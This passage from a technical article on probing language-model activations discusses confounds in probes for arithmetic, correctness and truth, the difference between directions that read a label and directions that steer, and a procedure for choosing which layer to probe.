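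If the probes were doing the addition themselves, they should be able to read the sum wherever they can read both numbers. At layer 5, probes made of small neural networks could read the individual digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the sum became readable only in much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes don't simply calculate the answer. They suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result, and don't claim that the model holds a clean copy of it.

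That conclusion seems reasonable, but the first digit is an unfortunate choice for settling the dispute. If the two numbers have hundreds digits h₁ and h₂, tens digits t₁ and t₂, and units digits u₁ and u₂, their sum is

100(h₁ + h₂) + 10(t₁ + t₂) + (u₁ + u₂)

This is linear in the six digits, so a linear classifier that could read all six accurately could find the first digit of the sum without the model having added anything. The early-layer test makes this less likely, but that probe had only 560 training problems to learn both how to read the digits and how to combine them. A later layer might just hold the same digits in a form that is easier for a probe to use. The units digit of the sum would be a better label, because a linear classifier can't work it out from the separate digits.

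Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, suggests a more general remedy: training the same probe on a plain list of the input digits. This probe's accuracy is the highest score that copies of the inputs can explain, so only a higher score on the model's activations shows that the model has combined them. For the first digit of a sum, the probe on the input list would score close to 100%, so a score of just over 90% on the activations wouldn't show that the model had combined the digits.

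Copies of the inputs are also more widespread than ordinary probes show. Shalev Merin took word problems, made ten versions of each that differed in only one digit, and subtracted the average vector of the ten from each version's vector. A linear probe could then read the digit at the last token with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three of the four models and at least 92% in the fourth. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, reached only 12% to 27% on the same problems. Even with 45,000 training questions, its best accuracy was 52%.

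A low score in a layer is weak evidence that the information is absent, because differences between the questions can hide it from the probe. In bare sums, where only the numbers vary, an ordinary probe read both numbers with at least 96% accuracy. In word problems, it could miss the same digit in a layer where the digit is still present.

### When the subject predicts correctness

Models are better at some subjects than others, and a correctness probe can use this difference. For example, Qwen3-1.7B answered 70 of Kazei's questions about history and 71 about cinema, counting only questions about events before the end of its training data.

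| Subject | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| History | 54 | 16 |
| Cinema | 19 | 52 |

Suppose a probe can tell history from cinema and knows nothing else. If it predicts "right" for every history question and "wrong" for every cinema question, it is correct on 54 + 52 = 106 of the 141 questions, or 75%. Always predicting "right" would give 52%. The AUROC, with ties counting as half, is

(54/73)(52/68) + ½ [(54/73)(16/68) + (19/73)(52/68)] ≈ 0.75

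This is as high as many published correctness probes score. A probe can read the subject in the first few layers, so a layer sweep would seem to show that the model already represents in those layers whether its answer will be right. The same probe would score at chance on questions from either subject alone.

Right and wrong answers have to be balanced within each subject, not just across the whole dataset. The example is already almost balanced overall, with 73 right answers and 68 wrong ones, but the subject is still a clue to whether an answer is right. Keeping 16 right and 16 wrong answers for history and 19 of each for cinema would remove that clue, but it would also discard half the questions.

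A less wasteful option is to calculate the AUROC within each subject and average the results. Researchers can also train the probe on some subjects and test it on others, so that it can't learn which of the test subjects are hard. This test is stricter, but a low score is harder to interpret because the signs of a wrong answer might differ between subjects such as history and cinema.

Researchers should also train a classifier on the text alone, using the same splits as the probe. Kazei did this on all 784 questions.

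| What the classifier uses | Accuracy for correctness |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always predicts "not correct") | 70.0% |
| Word counts | 76.7% |
| Simple text features and the subject | 77.9% |
| The same, plus how obscure or recent the fact is | 80.0% |
| Activations at the best layer | 82.4% |

The probe's advantage shrinks from 12.4 points to 2.4, a gap smaller than the variation between test splits. On the questions about obscure facts, the probe on activations scores 2.5 points lower than the best text-based classifier.

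In other models, the text doesn't fully explain the probe's accuracy. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probe beat the best text-based classifier by 25 and 21 points on two standard sets of factual questions, each with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Kazei suspects that the difference between models comes from how developers trained them after the initial training on text, because the probe had almost the same small advantage in a larger Qwen model as in the smaller one.

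A probe can also use prompt length as a clue. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe. The study also removed the part of each activation coordinate that length predicts linearly. This method works for any clue a researcher can express as a number.

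Truth probes can also rely on shortcuts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three tests in which the false answer, not the true one, has a property that usually accompanies truth. In one, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 and tells the model to put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]", so a probe that detects obedience to instructions will score the wrong answer higher. In the other two tests, the false answer is the more likely text or matches the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each of the eight existing probes they examined failed at least one test. If a probe has learned to detect obedience instead of truth, the layer where it performs best is the best layer for detecting obedience.

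### Rewording the statements

The wording of the data limits a sweep even when the data contains no shortcuts. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in ten models. They then altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered text, so the results don't just reflect old probes failing on a new style.

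Truth still became harder for probes to read when the text was altered. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was at least 0.96 on a set of simple statements in their original form, and it generally fell further as the altered text became less predictable to the model. Translation lowered it more than the predictability of the translated text would suggest, while negating the statements had little effect on the neural-network probes. The AUROC fell about as steeply on exam questions that the model could answer correctly as on the full set.

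Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and depends on statements closely resembling their training text. That may be partly true, but a typo in a name can also make it unclear whom a statement is about, and machine translation can change the statement's meaning. Either would lower the score even if the model knew the fact.

They reported only the best layer for each combination of model and probe, so their results don't show whether the peak moved. It might move if, for example, a model needs more layers to recognise a misspelled name. Running a sweep on two or three versions of the same statements would show whether the best layer depends on their wording.

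### Readable information that the model may not use

None of these remedies can show that the model uses what the probe reads. In Shalev Merin's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country that contains a given city. The prompt never named the country, but a probe could read it at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onward. Replacing the whole vector at that token with one from a prompt about another country didn't change the answer to that other country's capital. The model used the country at an earlier position, where replacing the vector did change the answer.

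Sadeghi and Becker asked whether the direction that reads a label best is also the best one for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. They compared a family of directions,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of the two classes, Σ describes how the vectors vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along the plain difference between the averages. A smaller λ corrects for the variation within each class.

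The correction helps a probe read the label, but it may not help with steering. Suppose one coordinate contains the label plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise. But changing the second coordinate doesn't change the label, so the part of a steering push along that coordinate is wasted.

The experiments fit this account for truth. The best probes had an AUROC of about 0.96 or more, but steering along their directions changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the plain difference. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the steering strength for each direction so that the side effects on unrelated text were equal. Across ten depths, three models and two labels (truth and sentiment), directions closer to the plain difference worked better for steering in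 59 of 60 cases.

The best layers for reading and steering also differed. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The steering columns give the effect of the plain difference, and they can't be compared because they use different scales.

| Layer (of 32) | Truth: probe AUROC | Truth: steering effect | Sentiment: probe AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.02 | 0.915 | 0.07 |
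| 10 | 0.946 | 0.46 | 0.971 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.33 | 0.980 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.07 | 0.970 | 1.10 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.01 | 0.964 | 1.14 |

At layer 28, the truth probe still worked well, but truth steering had almost no effect. Late layers can be steered, since the effect on sentiment was strongest there. However, the sentiment test measured whether the next word was positive, such as "great", and steering at a late layer can directly raise the scores of such words. Sadeghi and Becker allowed different side effects at different layers, so small differences between rows mean little, but the differing side effects are unlikely to explain a fall from 0.46 to 0.01.

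*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read the carries in addition problems about equally well at every layer. Pushing the model's activations along the probes' directions didn't change the carries as intended. The model might not use the carries that the probes found, or the probes' directions might be poor for steering.

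### A procedure for choosing a layer

1. Decide on the label and the token to read, and divide the questions into training, validation and test sets. Keep reworded copies, paired statements and different answers to the same question in the same set.
2. Train classifiers on word counts, prompt length and subject. If they do nearly as well as a probe usually does on this label, balance the labels within each subject or collect better questions before going further.
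3. Train a linear probe at every layer with the same settings, including the same rescaling of the coordinates, and score each one on the validation set.
4. Find the highest score, then list every layer whose gap from it is smaller than about one standard error, calculated on the same questions.
5. Choose a layer from that list. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the highest score, which is a clear rule for breaking ties. If the list covers a long stretch of the network, a layer near its middle is probably safer, because a small change in the data is less likely to push it off the flat part of the curve.
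6. If there are too few labels to compare layers, use a depth fixed in advance, such as 60%. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found that fixed rules did worse than a method that chose layers by cross-validation, but on a flat curve the loss is small. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their depth at 44% and lost at most 0.006 in AUROC compared with the best layer they tried.
7. Score the chosen layer once on the test set, and report that score with the full validation curve and the text-only results. Then repeat the sweep on reworded questions to see whether the same layers still do well.
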